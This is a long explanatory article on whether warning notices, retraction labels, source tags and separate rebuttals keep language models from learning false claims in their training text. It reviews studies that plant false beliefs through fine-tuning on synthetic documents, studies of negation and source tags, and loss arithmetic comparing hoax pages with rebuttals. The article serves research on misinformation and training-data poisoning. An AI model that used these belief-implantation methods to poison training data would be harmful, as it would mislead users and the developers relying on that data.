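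Second, the apparent reliability of the source made no clear difference. The planted beliefs stayed about equally strong whether the researchers rewrote the documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the beliefs somewhat on certain tests, though it also changed the documents in other ways. Consistency mattered much more. Documents that stated the claim clearly and did not contradict its background story worked best, whether or not they looked realistic. A document with a notice had a sentence or two of denial followed by several hundred tokens of consistent, direct assertion.

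### An instruction to pretend

One form of warning did stop the model from learning the claims. Slocum and colleagues again used conversations, but opened each with a system prompt, the block of standing instructions that comes before the user's first message. The prompt contained the false account, a label saying it was false, and an instruction to pretend during the conversation that it was true. When the researchers removed the system prompt for testing and asked their questions as usual, the model's answers no longer showed belief in the claims in any of the four classes.

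The same kind of instruction worked less well at the top of ordinary documents, though still better than any plain notice. It prevented all belief in the egregious claims, but some belief in the more plausible ones remained. It also substantially lowered scores on the test that sets the two accounts side by side. The instruction and the conversational format both seem to have helped, since plain notices in conversations did little and the instruction in documents worked only partly.

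A related technique has worked against unwanted habits. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on Spanish replies in all capital letters. During training they added an instruction to speak Spanish. When they removed it, the model still wrote in capitals but answered in English. In both experiments, an instruction that accounted for the behaviour during training kept it from carrying over to ordinary use. The Spanish test concerned a style of writing, so it supports the pretend result only by analogy.

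Web publishers could hardly copy this approach. A journal cannot ask readers of a retracted paper to pretend its findings are true, and crawlers do not collect web pages as conversations with system prompts. The pretend test is more useful as evidence that a model can train on a false claim many times without coming to believe it. A plain statement that the claim is false was not enough to prevent that belief.

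### From fine-tuning to the web

It is unclear how much of this applies to a model that reads a labelled falsehood during pretraining, because the experiment differs from that situation in several ways. Not all of these differences make the web look safer.

The largest difference is the amount of text about one claim. Half of the documents in each main training run promoted the same falsehood. In a pretraining dataset of ten trillion tokens, those 20 million tokens would be one part in 500,000. When Slocum and colleagues varied the number of documents, belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and more documents helped with egregious claims.

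Smaller amounts can have an effect, though. Tian and Rizoiu also used real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and police had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers put 100 short passages from the posts into a training text of 256,000 tokens, where they made up less than 2% of the total. When asked for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires, the resulting models asserted in 15 of 36 answers that there had been arson arrests. Models trained on neutral text did so in 1 of 36.

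Models trained on corrected versions of the posts made the assertion in 3 of 36 answers. Those versions replaced the false account with the accurate one, whereas Slocum and colleagues left the false text intact beneath their notices. Rewriting the claim may therefore protect a model better than labelling it. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different models, claims and tests. The bushfire results also varied between training runs, from 2 of 12 answers to 8 of 12.

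Another difference is that Slocum and colleagues trained a finished assistant, while a model is trained on most web pages before it becomes one. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, show that this timing can matter. They trained finished assistants on synthetic documents about invented companies and people, and the models became worse at telling fact from fiction in general. One version of Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1% before the training. A model in that state may also be bad at judging a notice that a document is fake.

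The researchers then trained the earlier, pretrained version of the model on the same documents and added the resulting changes to the finished assistant. The resulting model gave Harry Potter a 25% chance of being real. In a separate test with five false claims, this approach planted them almost as strongly as training the assistant directly (82 against 93 on a 100-point scale), with far less confusion between fact and fiction. So models can absorb false claims even when the training isn't done on a finished assistant. These results don't show whether notices would work better at the earlier stage. Slocum and colleagues' models may also have had less of this confusion because their recipe included a tag at the start of each document. When Nutter and colleagues added such a tag, most of the confusion disappeared.

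Narrow fine-tuning also leaves marks that ordinary pretraining might not. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) looked for these marks using five of the same claims, including those about Kansas and Roman concrete. In Slocum and colleagues' own version of this test, models trained without the tag or the web pages showed signs of the planted subject in their internal activity even while processing unrelated text. A claim this prominent inside the model may be harder for a notice to suppress than one of the millions in its pretraining data.

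Pretraining experiments provide some evidence that models can connect a line at the top of a page with the text below. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes models with 1.6 billion weights, trained on 160 billion tokens of web text with each page's source address attached. After training, adding an address to the prompt steered what the models wrote. This makes it more plausible that a consistent label could have an effect in pretraining. But an address identifies a page's source, and a model that has learned to imitate different sources hasn't necessarily learned which to disbelieve.

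The training mix also contained no rival accounts, such as articles explaining what had really happened in Kansas. Llama's pretraining data probably included some, so the false documents had to overcome true information, but they came last and in far greater numbers. On the web, true and false accounts are mixed together, and separate rebuttals may provide some of the protection that notices failed to provide.

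The notices were also closer to the "RETRACTED:" that PubMed puts before a title, or to a one-line banner above an otherwise unchanged paper, than to a good fact-check. They labeled a document as fake, and the longer ones identified the false parts, but they did not come from a named fact-checker or set out evidence the way PolitiFact did for hydroxychloroquine. So the result is more worrying for attached warnings of this kind than for full fact-check articles.

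In one respect, the experiment tested warnings under better conditions than the web offers, because every false document had a notice in plain text directly above the claim. On the web, many copies of a false claim never had a warning or lose it before they become training text. If notices on every copy barely affect a model's belief in a plausible claim, there is little reason to expect more from notices on a few.

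Other experiments support the basic finding that models take up false claims from documents. The firmer beliefs in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* came from 25 copies of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, each trained on 10,000 documents about a different false claim. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes similar training of a Llama model on 10,000 documents mentioning that honey spoils quickly. It reports that fine-tuned models generally kept to false claims through three stress tests. These results concern whether models take up false claims, so they do not confirm the finding about notices, which rests on a small set of claims.

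Larger models do not seem to resist the documents better. Slocum and colleagues found that belief in planted claims stayed level or rose with size across models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. In OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series, which they trained on conversations, the largest model adopted the claims most strongly. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may respond to notices differently.

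The difference between absurd and plausible claims is probably the part of the result that matters most for the web. The notice helped with the claim that New Zealand has a third main island, which a model already has good reason to reject. The claims that mislead people tend to be more like the subtle ones or the false news events, where the notices helped least. In the spring of 2020, for example, the idea that a familiar malaria drug might work against a new virus contradicted nothing obvious, so a model would have needed the warning.

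## Why can a model learn a claim without its warning, and when does a label work?

The notices may have done so little because training never checks whether a model heeds them. In pretraining, and in fine-tuning on documents, a program scores the model only on how well it predicts each token. The loss is the average of these scores over a text of N tokens:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(x_t | x_1 … x_(t−1))

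Here p is the probability the model assigned to token t, given all the tokens before it. With natural logarithms, a token assigned a probability of 60% adds 0.51 to the sum, and one assigned 10% adds 2.30. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average.

### A false article under a warning

Suppose a 1,000-token article claims that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19, and a 20-token warning above it calls the article false. (All the numbers here are invented.) The model starts with an average loss of 3.0 per token on the warning and 2.5 on the article, so its average loss on the whole document is (20 × 3.0 + 1,000 × 2.5) / 1,020, or about 2.51. Learning to predict the warning perfectly would lower this only to 2.45, while reducing the loss on the article by 10% would lower it to 2.26.

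The length of the warning is not the main problem, though. Every token of the article comes after the warning, so the loss depends on how probable the model finds the claim once it has read the warning. The formula contains no term for what the model would say if the warning were absent. Take the single token "cures" in the article's first sentence, and two ways in which training might turn out:

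| | Probability of "cures" after the warning | Loss on that token | Probability of "cures" with no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.10 |
| The claim spreads | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The claim stays behind the warning | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.10 |

A publisher would want the last row, but the loss on this document is the same in the last two.

A model could learn a claim without its warning even if it understood the warning perfectly. An article with a warning on top still asserts its claim, so the model should predict that the claim comes next. Further down the page, the article's earlier sentences make each repetition of the claim easy to predict, and the warning adds little to that prediction.

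The outcome must therefore depend on something other than this document's loss. The model uses the same weights to continue the article and to answer a plain question about the drug, so a change that makes the claim more probable in the article will tend to make it more probable in the answer, unless other training text counteracts it. The model has already trained on plenty of text that counteracts an absurd claim, which may be why notices worked better for absurd claims. This explanation is inferred from the formula, and nobody has shown that it is what happened in the notice experiments.

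### Learning which source to trust

Other training text can teach a model to treat labelled statements differently. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) showed this with labels that meant nothing to the model at the start.

The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, on facts about 4,000 famous people, replacing each name with an alias, a random string such as "xyz". Some documents were definitions, which contained a tag (also a random string), an alias and a real name, in effect "[tag] xyz Cleopatra". Others were questions and answers that gave facts about an alias, for instance that xyz was a queen.

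In the first stage of training, one tag appeared only on true definitions, where the answers to questions about an alias were consistent with the person named in its definition. Another tag appeared only on false definitions, which might link "abc" to Socrates when the answer to where abc lived was the United Kingdom. A model could predict the answers better by relying on definitions with the first tag and ignoring those with the second.

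The second stage contained definitions of new aliases and no questions. These definitions were all true, whichever tag they had, so a model that ignored the tags would have learned both groups equally well. But when the researchers asked about the new aliases, the model did better on those whose definitions had the reliable tag. The gap was small but statistically significant over 20 repetitions. It was wider when the researchers asked directly which name an alias stood for, although the model then got fewer answers right overall.

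The model predicted both groups of definitions equally well in training, with essentially identical loss, but still took up one group more than the other. This is a measured case of the pattern in the invented table.

The model relied more on a tag the more often it was right. When each tag was right half the time, the model ignored it. When each was right 95% of the time, the tags outweighed the evidence in the questions and answers, and the model adopted false definitions with the reliable tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag. A model can therefore pick up the occasional errors of a label that is nearly always right.

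*Taken out of context* (2023) reports a similar result from a much larger model, GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. The researchers fine-tuned it on descriptions of 60 fictitious chatbots. Two invented news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of each chatbot. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included a description with no source, which agreed with one of the two. The researchers then asked the model about the other 20.

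| How often the extra descriptions agreed with TechNews | How often the model gave TechNews's version of the other chatbots |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

Here the model only had to recall a description. The researchers also tested whether it would act on the more reliable source's description, but the early results were inconclusive.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets both experiments as a kind of inference, in which a source's reliability is the hypothesis that best explains the rest of the training data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues are more cautious and say they have no conclusive explanation. They did find a clue in the gradients, the weight changes that training on a given text would produce. The gradients for definitions with the reliable tag were more closely aligned with those for the matching questions and answers, so learning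 such a definition would also move the model towards the right answers.

They also checked whether the model had stored the tags. They applied a simple classifier to its internal activity while it answered a question about an alias, and the classifier could not identify which tag the definition had carried. So the model probably does not store a claim with a "doubtful" mark and use that mark later, the way some psychologists think people do. The tag seems to matter during learning, and if so, a label that arrives after training is too late to help.

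All the experiment's data were artificial. Even in the first stage, false definitions with the unreliable tag slightly harmed the model's answers, so the tag weakened learning but did not prevent it. Judging by the direct question, the model learned definitions with a brand-new tag better than those with the reliable tag, which the researchers could not explain. When they merged the two stages into one, the model learned definitions with the reliable tag better. Among Pythia models, the effect became noticeable at a billion weights and was stronger in larger models, though a far smaller model trained from scratch on a simple number task also showed it weakly.

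### Why a one-off disclaimer is different

In the first stage of that experiment, training pushed the model to tell the tags apart because doing so would lower its loss over thousands of questions. If a true definition lets the model raise the probability of a correct answer from 0.2 to 0.6, for example, the loss on that answer falls by 1.10. Relying on a false definition would make the correct answer less probable and raise the loss.

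The notice experiments were different. Slocum and colleagues put their notice on every synthetic document about a claim, and no other text in the training mix depended on whether the claim was true, so taking the notice into account would not have improved the model's predictions anywhere.

Even a notice in plain English may need such an introduction. Pretraining had taught the model what "false" means, and the model could identify the documents as false when asked, but knowing what a word means may not change how a model learns from the text around it. In a small test that bears on this, Krasheninnikov and colleagues skipped the first stage and used "is" and "is not" in place of the random tags. The model did better on the "is" statements when asked for the name behind an alias, but did equally well on both kinds when asked about the person's attributes, such as the country where they lived.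 The word "not" influenced what the model repeated, but didn't stop it from using the denied statement.

Citing famous institutions in the training documents did not make models learn Slocum and colleagues' false claims better, though it should have if pretraining teaches models which sources to trust. Perhaps an institution's name in the middle of an article is too unreliable a signal, since real hoaxes also cite Stanford, whereas the laboratory tags were always in the same place and always right.

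### Confining a claim to its tag

A label would also work if the model used the labelled claim only when the label was present, as in the last row of the invented table. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (November 2026) comes close to testing this directly. The goal was a model that would accept any claim placed in a special tag in its prompt and otherwise behave normally. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 497,000 documents covering 1,025 claims. Each document followed a tag stating its claim, and the loss covered only the document.

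The researchers tried three learning rates, which set how large each adjustment to the weights is: 0.00006, 0.00012 and 0.00024. With a false claim in the tag, all three rates produced the same level of belief within 64 steps. Without the tag, belief stayed where it had been before training at the lowest rate, but the model came to believe the claims at both higher rates.

These runs produced two outcomes that the loss on a labelled document cannot distinguish. The models differed only when the tag was absent, because of a training setting that no publisher controls. Larger training steps may change the weights too broadly for the effect to stay tied to the tag, though the researchers did not test why.

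A single comparison on one small model is not enough to show that a low learning rate makes warnings work. The training mix described in the paper also contains about 29,000 ordinary exchanges in which the tag was missing, empty or irrelevant and the target was the original model's answer. These examples score the model on what it says without the label, which the loss on a labelled document does not do. Web pages with banners come with no such examples.

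The tag also differed from a warning by stating the claim, so the document that followed was less surprising and the model had less to learn from it. A banner that reads only "this article is false" leaves the article as surprising as before. This can't be the whole explanation, because Slocum and colleagues' longer notice summarised the false account and still failed for plausible claims, while their instruction to pretend succeeded.

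### How models process "not"

Warnings are negative statements, and language models handle negation less well than their fluency suggests. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote 648 pairs of short prompts that differed only in a word such as "not", for example "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and the same sentence with "is not". They tested whether six open models scored the right next word higher than the wrong one. The models were right on 92% to 97% of the positive prompts but only 45% to 58% of the negative ones, where they made errors such as "An animal that cannot fly is a bird".

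Yet in 95% to 98% of the pairs, adding the negative word shifted the models' scores towards the right answer, though often not far enough. Zhou and colleagues traced the errors to attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to the current position. Some heads in the later layers promote whatever usually goes with a concept, even when "not" comes before it. When the researchers disabled attention in those layers, accuracy on negative prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama 3.1 and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral. The reliance on usual associations seems to form early in pretraining, since accuracy on negative prompts first plunged and then partly recovered across successive saved copies of OLMo 2.

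Text that denies a claim can therefore still make a model more likely to produce the claim's words. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) reports a similar effect for advice from bad sources. Two models answered multiple-choice questions after reading a hint and a statement of how accurate its source was. Both moved towards the hinted answer when the stated accuracy was 25%, which is no better than guessing, and even when it was 0%, which should have made them less likely to choose it.

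Both studies concern text that a model is reading, so they don't show what it learns from a denial in its training data. The notices probably didn't fail because the model misunderstood them, since it recognised the labelled documents as false when it read them. The studies are more useful as evidence about wording. Zhou and colleagues found that models process "not Y" mostly by building a representation of an alternative, and only secondarily by suppressing Y. The middle layers promoted "solid" for "not a gas" and "America" for "not in Asia". The researchers found signs of an alternative in more than 80% of their examples and signs of suppression in just over 30%.

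"Hydroxychloroquine does not cure COVID-19" offers no obvious alternative, so a model may have little to learn in place of the false claim. A correction can supply that alternative by stating what is true ("in randomised trials, patients who took the drug did no better than those who did not"). This is an extrapolation from short prompts, but it fits the bushfire experiment, where rewritten posts did far less harm than the originals.

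### Training with source labels

Developers already have a label for nearly every web page: its address. Several groups have left it in the training text, mostly to help models learn faster rather than to make them disbelieve bad sources, but their results show how labels affect models at a larger scale.

*Physics of Language Models* (2024) made an early argument for labelling training text. It describes models trained on invented biographies. One eighth of the text was useful, meaning that it covered people who each appeared 100 times, and the rest was junk about people who hardly ever appeared twice. The junk cut the useful knowledge that a model stored for its size by a factor of up to 20. When a special token came before every useful biography, the cut was only a factor of two, although nobody had told the model what the token meant. But the useful biographies were no truer than the junk,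 only repeated more often. Popular hoaxes are repeated too, so a model that learns to favour sources whose statements recur elsewhere may favour the sites that spread them.

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* reports that a model with 1.6 billion weights, trained on real web pages labeled with their site addresses, matched an ordinary model trained on 50% more text. Replacing each site's address with a random code worked equally well, so the benefit came from information about which pages belonged together. This did not require the model to have any prior information about sites like Wikipedia or 4chan.

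In the same experiments, a model trained with addresses on every page averaged 50.3 on ten standard tests when given no address, compared with 55.7 for an ordinary model. Some of what it had learned was apparently available only with a label in view. A warning should have this effect on a false claim, but developers generally want knowledge from labelled pages to carry over to unlabelled questions. The researchers removed the dependence on addresses by training on pages without them for the last 10% of the run. The same method might also separate false claims from their warnings, though nobody appears to have tested this.

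Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, could not reproduce the gain from that recipe with their own data and tests. They did find that a model of similar size trained with full addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion, but only when the test prompt included five worked examples. A quality score from 0 to 5, which is more like a reliability label than an address is, gave no clear benefit, and adding it to the address cancelled the address's advantage. *Beyond URLs* (2025) later reported that quality scores do help if they are fine-grained enough, though why such labels work is still unclear.

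Training with labels can make a model perform worse when the labels are missing at use. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained small models on artificial languages and labelled half the texts with the grammar that produced them. The labels improved average prediction only if they were also present when the researchers used the model. Given the first five tokens of an unlabelled text, a model trained without labels completed it grammatically 81% of the time, while a model trained with full labels never did. Given 50 tokens, the two models did about equally well (83% and 82%).

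The model trained with labels had apparently come to depend on them, and was worse at identifying what kind of text a short passage was. If warnings had the same effect, a model trained with them might become worse at recognising that a short post is false when it has no warning. Similarly, labels on some posts can make people find the unlabelled ones more credible.

### Conditions for a label to work

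A label is more likely to work if it takes one fixed form and appears on many different claims. The random codes show that it need not mean anything at first, as long as it is consistent. The number of different claims seems to matter more than the number of documents about each one. In the experiments with the prompt tag, the untrained model treated 9% of new claims placed in the tag as true on simple questions. This rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000, while going beyond about 100 documents per claim added little. Warnings on the web, however, are worded in many different ways. *Physics of Language Models* reports that a special token on all the junk worked as well as one on the useful text, but notes that real junk comes from so many sites that a shared token would be hard to assign.

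The training data must also include unlabelled text that regularly contradicts the claims labelled "false". Otherwise, a model can't learn that the label should change what it learns from a page. The label must also be right much more than half the time, since Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model learned nothing from a label that was right 50% of the time.

Position probably also matters. A model that reads from left to right cannot use a label to interpret a claim that comes before it. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues put the tag after the name, at the end of the definition, the effect disappeared when they asked for names directly and was weaker on other questions. Word order affected their results in other ways too, so this only suggests that a Community Note may work less well because it follows its post. *Beyond URLs* did find a benefit from labels at the end of a page, where the model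 has to predict them, but that might teach a model to recognise dubious text rather than to learn less from it.

Even a label at the top of a document can become separated from the claim, because training software often cuts long documents into pieces. Fan and colleagues repeated their labels at the start of each piece, but a banner appears only once, so later pieces would look like ordinary text.

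Nearly every copy of the claim needs the label. The invented example had no loss term for what the model says about the claim when no warning is in view. An unlabelled copy adds one, and it directly rewards the model for asserting the claim. Finally, if models process negation mainly by building an alternative to the negated claim, a label should work better when it says what is true.

A developer who labels training data could meet most of these conditions, because they control the format and position of the labels and the training mix. A publisher controls little beyond its own pages. PubMed's "RETRACTED:" is about as good as a publisher's label gets, because it has a fixed form, comes before the title and appears on retracted papers of every kind. But it does not include the correct information, and copies of the paper on other sites may lack the label.

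## Can separate debunking articles outweigh repeated false claims?

Learning to predict the text of a separate rebuttal can make a model assign a lower probability to the false claim, even when the context contains no warning. The model doesn't have to connect a label with the text beneath it. But every page that repeats the claim counteracts this effect, and a popular hoax may appear on many more pages than its rebuttals do.

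### What the training loss rewards

Suppose the training text asks many times whether hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19, and answers "yes" F times and "no" T times. A model that gives "yes" the probability p and "no" the rest has a total loss on these answers of

loss = −F log p − T log(1 − p)

This is smallest when p = F / (F + T), the share of "yes" answers in the text. If F = 900 and T = 100, the best p is 0.9. Nothing in the formula favours the true answer, so a model with no other information would copy the frequencies in the text.

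The answers users see may be more lopsided than the model's probabilities. If the software always picks the most likely answer, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 51% will answer "yes" every time. Rebuttals that raised the probability of "no" from 10% to 40% would therefore not change the answer.

Real models differ from this baseline because they have learned other information relevant to the claim, and because the text before an answer indicates what kind of page the answer is on.

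### Counting 900 pages against 100

Suppose that 900 pages repeat a false claim once each and 100 pages rebut it. By page count, the rebuttals have a 10% share. But a rebuttal usually has to state the claim in order to deny it, so a count of statements gives a different answer:

| What is counted (all numbers invented) | Statements of the claim | Statements of the truth | Share for the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
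| Pages only | 900 | 100 | 10.0% |
| Each rebuttal gives the claim once and the truth once | 1,000 | 100 | 9.1% |
| Each rebuttal gives the claim three times and the truth once | 1,200 | 100 | 7.7% |
| Each rebuttal gives the claim once and the truth three times | 1,000 | 300 | 23.1% |
| Claim once, truth once, after deduplication cuts the 900 pages to 60 | 160 | 100 | 38.5% |

Restating the claim has little effect here because the rebuttals are rare, but it matters more when they are common. Suppose every rebuttal stated the claim once and the truth once. With 900 rebuttals and 900 false pages, half of the pages would be rebuttals, but only a third of the statements would be true. Adding more rebuttals could never raise the share of true statements above half.

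This assumes the worst case, in which a model treats "a viral video claims that the drug cures COVID-19" as one more assertion that the drug cures COVID-19. A model that fully accounted for the words "a viral video claims that" would learn to predict the claim only after such phrases, so the restatement would do no harm. Real models probably fall between these extremes, because they handle negation unevenly.

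A rebuttal can also correct one false part of a claim while teaching models another. To separate the parts of the Australian bushfire story, Tian and Rizoiu wrote new training passages that varied the number of people (24 or 183) and the wording (charged over alleged deliberately lit fires, or arrested for arson). Models trained on passages with the correct number but the false wording asserted arson arrests in 58.3% of answers, compared with 66.7% when both parts were wrong. With the accurate wording, no model made the assertion, even when the number was wrong. A fact-check headlined "Police arrested 24 people for arson, not 183" would correct the number but repeat the false claim about arson arrests.

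The last row of the table matters most for a hoax that spreads by copying. Deduplication can reduce 900 identical posts to a few, while rebuttals written by different organisations remain as separate documents. If the hoax had many different versions, those would remain too.

### Plain truths against plain falsehoods

In *Layer of Truth* (revised February 2026), Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka varied the proportions of true and false text in training data and measured the effect on language models. They continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights, on text about 52 simple facts. Each fact had a true version and a plausible false one, such as Paris or Marseille for the capital of France. The text stated these versions in the style of encyclopedias, news reports, social media posts, forum threads and academic papers. The researchers tracked the models' written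 answers and the difference in log-probability between the true and false answers.

| False share of the training text | Rate at which models preferred the false answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | Above 55%, with a peak of about 64% in the 7B model |

Typically 25% to 35% of the written answers matched neither the true nor the false version, and this hardly changed as the false share rose. With more falsehoods, the models mostly gave wrong answers in place of right ones, rather than vaguer answers. With an even mixture, true answers probably remained modestly more common than false ones, perhaps because the models had already learned these facts in their original pretraining.

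Models often kept their preference through a long stretch of training and then switched within a few checkpoints, so a test partway through could show no change shortly before the switch. When all the text was false, a visible shift came after about 1,000 of roughly 12,000 training steps. Models shifted more on common, concrete facts than on specialised or dated ones, so being well known did not protect a fact that the training text repeatedly contradicted.

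This is partly encouraging for corrections, since a 90% share of true text kept false answers rare. But the true text stated that Paris is the capital of France without mentioning Marseille or anyone who had claimed otherwise. The experiment therefore shows how well ordinary accurate pages counteract false ones. Real rebuttals might do worse because they restate the falsehood.

The training text also contained only these facts, and long training on it damaged the models. Early in training, they could defend a false answer fluently, for instance by saying that helium has the atomic number 4 "because it has 4 protons". Later, they kept the false answer but often repeated words in loops when asked to justify it. The percentages are a poor guide to what the same mixture would do as a tiny part of a web-sized dataset.

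### Why it matters whether the errors agree

A mixture of true and false pages can contain one falsehood repeated many times or many unrelated mistakes. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) reports that whether the truth gains any advantage depends on which of these the mixture contains.

Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems. In the main experiments, each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version, the errors were random. In another, they were coherent, meaning that a single false rule produced all the wrong answers to a given type of problem. An example of such a rule is to expand a(b + c) as ab + c. The models then had to divide their probability between the correct solution and every wrong solution that the error generator could have written:

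share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each possible wrong solution))

A model that merely copied the training frequencies would score 50%. The largest of the main models, with 86 million weights, favored the correct solution over random errors, with a score of 59.0%. The score on a second set of problems was 59.4%. Smaller models did not favor the correct solution on the first set.

The models did not filter out the coherent false rules at all. The correct share was between 43.5% and 48.8% across the four model sizes, slightly below half mainly because the false solutions were shorter, and shorter text tends to get a higher probability. When Krestnikov compared solutions of equal length, the share was 46.7% to 49.3%.

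### The withdrawn compression argument

An earlier version of the paper offered an attractive explanation for the difference. Training a model to predict text is mathematically equivalent to compressing it. A model can compress all the correct solutions into one rule but has to memorise random errors one by one, so it should favour the truth. A coherent false rule compresses about as well as the true one, so the model should have little preference between them. On this account, the more complicated the system of errors, the more strongly a model should favour the truth.

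Krestnikov's first test overstated the effect of adding a second false rule. With one false rule per type of problem, the smallest model ranked the correct solution above a wrong one 47% of the time. With two, chosen at random for each problem, it did so 79% of the time. But when Krestnikov added up the wrong solutions, the correct share was almost the same, 47.9% with one rule and 47.8% with two. The first test compares the correct solution with only one wrong solution, so a model with no preference for the truth can score well. If it copies the frequencies in its training data and gives the correct solution 50% and each of two wrong solutions 25%, the correct solution ranks above either wrong one, even though the wrong solutions together also get 50%.

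A second test kept a single false rule but increased the number of constants it stored from 1 to 64. In the model with 86 million weights, the correct share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when measured against the one wrong solution in the training text, but fell from 55.6% to 51.3% when measured against all the solutions the rule could have produced. Krestnikov withdrew both tests as evidence for compression and now treats the idea as a motivation for the work.

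The outcome seems to depend instead on whether the model can predict the error. In a further experiment, the wrong answer either varied at random or depended on the last digit of a number in the problem, a pattern the model could learn. Across models with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights, the correct share was about 55% to 57% with random errors and 43% to 45% with the learnable pattern. The correct answer still beat the wrong answer that the pattern selected, and the lower share could reflect less confidence in the arithmetic. The result on coherent errors also has an unexplained exception. In the test with constants, the simplest rule was a single false rule, yet the correct share against it was 55.6%.

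Krestnikov studied small models trained on artificial mathematics and makes no claims about commercial systems. In a limited test on Wikipedia paragraphs, the models again failed to filter out falsehoods, this time created by replacing names consistently (every "France" with "Japan", for instance).

### Frequency and agreement together

With coherent errors, Krestnikov's smallest model followed the majority closely. It preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the training text used the false rule, in 85% when 70% did, and in 90% when 80% did. Each problem had only one false solution, so the splitting problem doesn't affect these figures.

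Random errors were far less effective in large numbers. With four random errors for every correct solution, a model that copied the frequencies would give the correct solution a probability of 20%. The model with 86 million weights gave it about 36%.

In the counting example, much depends on whether the 900 pages make the same claim. If each named a different bogus cure for COVID-19, each cure would have only one page supporting it, and 100 pages agreeing that there was no known cure would easily outweigh any of them. But the pages spreading a hoax usually name the same drug and tell much the same story, so their influence adds up.

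The same effect can weaken rebuttals that differ from one another. One fact-check may call a claim false, another may call it unproven, and a third may warn of side effects. All three are reasonable, but the model then has three different messages to learn, while the hoax repeats a single one. This is an extrapolation from Krestnikov's problems, and it suggests that fact-checkers could have more effect together if they stated the same plain conclusion.

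### Style, variety and plausibility

Pages also differ in how much a model learns from them. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on invented biographies of 1,000 people. Each person had two conflicting sets of details, and each set appeared in five texts written in its own style. The model gave the newspaper version a higher probability than the social media version in 60.7% of tests, and than the novel-style version in 63.9%. Correctly spelled versions scored higher than poorly spelled ones in 59.5%. Scientific prose did about as well as newspaper prose.

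By this measure, a professionally written fact-check has a small advantage over a careless post, but a false story on a polished website would have the same advantage. The advantage also depends on how often other training text agrees with each style. When the researchers added plain biographies of other people that agreed with the novel-style details nine times as often as with the newspaper-style ones, the model's preference reversed. When the added biographies agreed with both equally often, the preference disappeared.

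Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that models learn to favour whatever kind of text tends to agree with the rest of the data, which is similar to what the earlier experiments with random tags and invented news sources found. Models may therefore learn to favour fact-checks less than ordinary news reports, because fact-checks contradict claims that many other pages repeat. This is a guess, and fact-checks also agree with a great deal of accurate text.

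Language models learn a fact better from varied text than from copies of one statement. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares training Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion weights on one repeated statement of a fact with training them on varied questions about it. Models trained on the repeated statement often gave roughly the right answer but failed strict grading when they had to apply the fact or combine it with others. Training longer on the same statement did not consistently help. Ten fact-checks by different writers should therefore protect a model better than ten copies of one agency report, but a hoax that people retell in their own words has the same advantage.

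The plausibility of the false claim also matters. If it contradicts much of what a model has learned, that knowledge counts against it along with the rebuttals, but if it is plausible, the rebuttals are most of what counts against it.

None of these studies trained models on actual fact-checks. In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025), researchers came closer by fine-tuning on false claims paired with explicit corrections, which made up 5–10% of the training tokens. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose by 12 percentage points, and the rate at which the model rejected misinformation rose by 30. But the researchers chose and labelled the pairs so that every false claim came with its correction, while most copies of a false claim on the web appear without one.

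### When the correction comes later

Rebuttals usually appear after the claims they address, so a model may learn the falsehood before a later round of training includes the correction. To test this, Tian and Rizoiu took models that had learned false capitals and trained them further on geography that left out the affected countries. The number of answers that began with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Removing false pages from future training data may therefore do little to correct a model that has already learned from them.

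Training on the true capitals worked much better, at least for direct questions. After training on true statements for as many steps as it had trained on false ones, a small Qwen model preferred the right capital in 96.4% to 100% of comparisons. One Llama model and one Gemma model also kept their corrected answers through further training on unrelated text.

The correction did not always repair tasks that used the fact. When the original false statements had replaced the true ones, the corrected Qwen models chose the right city in the city-guessing game only 10.8% of the time, below the 12.5% expected by chance. Models that had never learned the false capitals but had received the same extra training scored 88.4%. The corrected models had scored above 80% before the correction, so the correction itself seems to have caused the drop. When true and false statements had appeared side by side,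 as they do on the web, the score fell only from 88.8% to 82.7%, and the models did not differ consistently from those without the false training. Each comparison used three runs of one small model.

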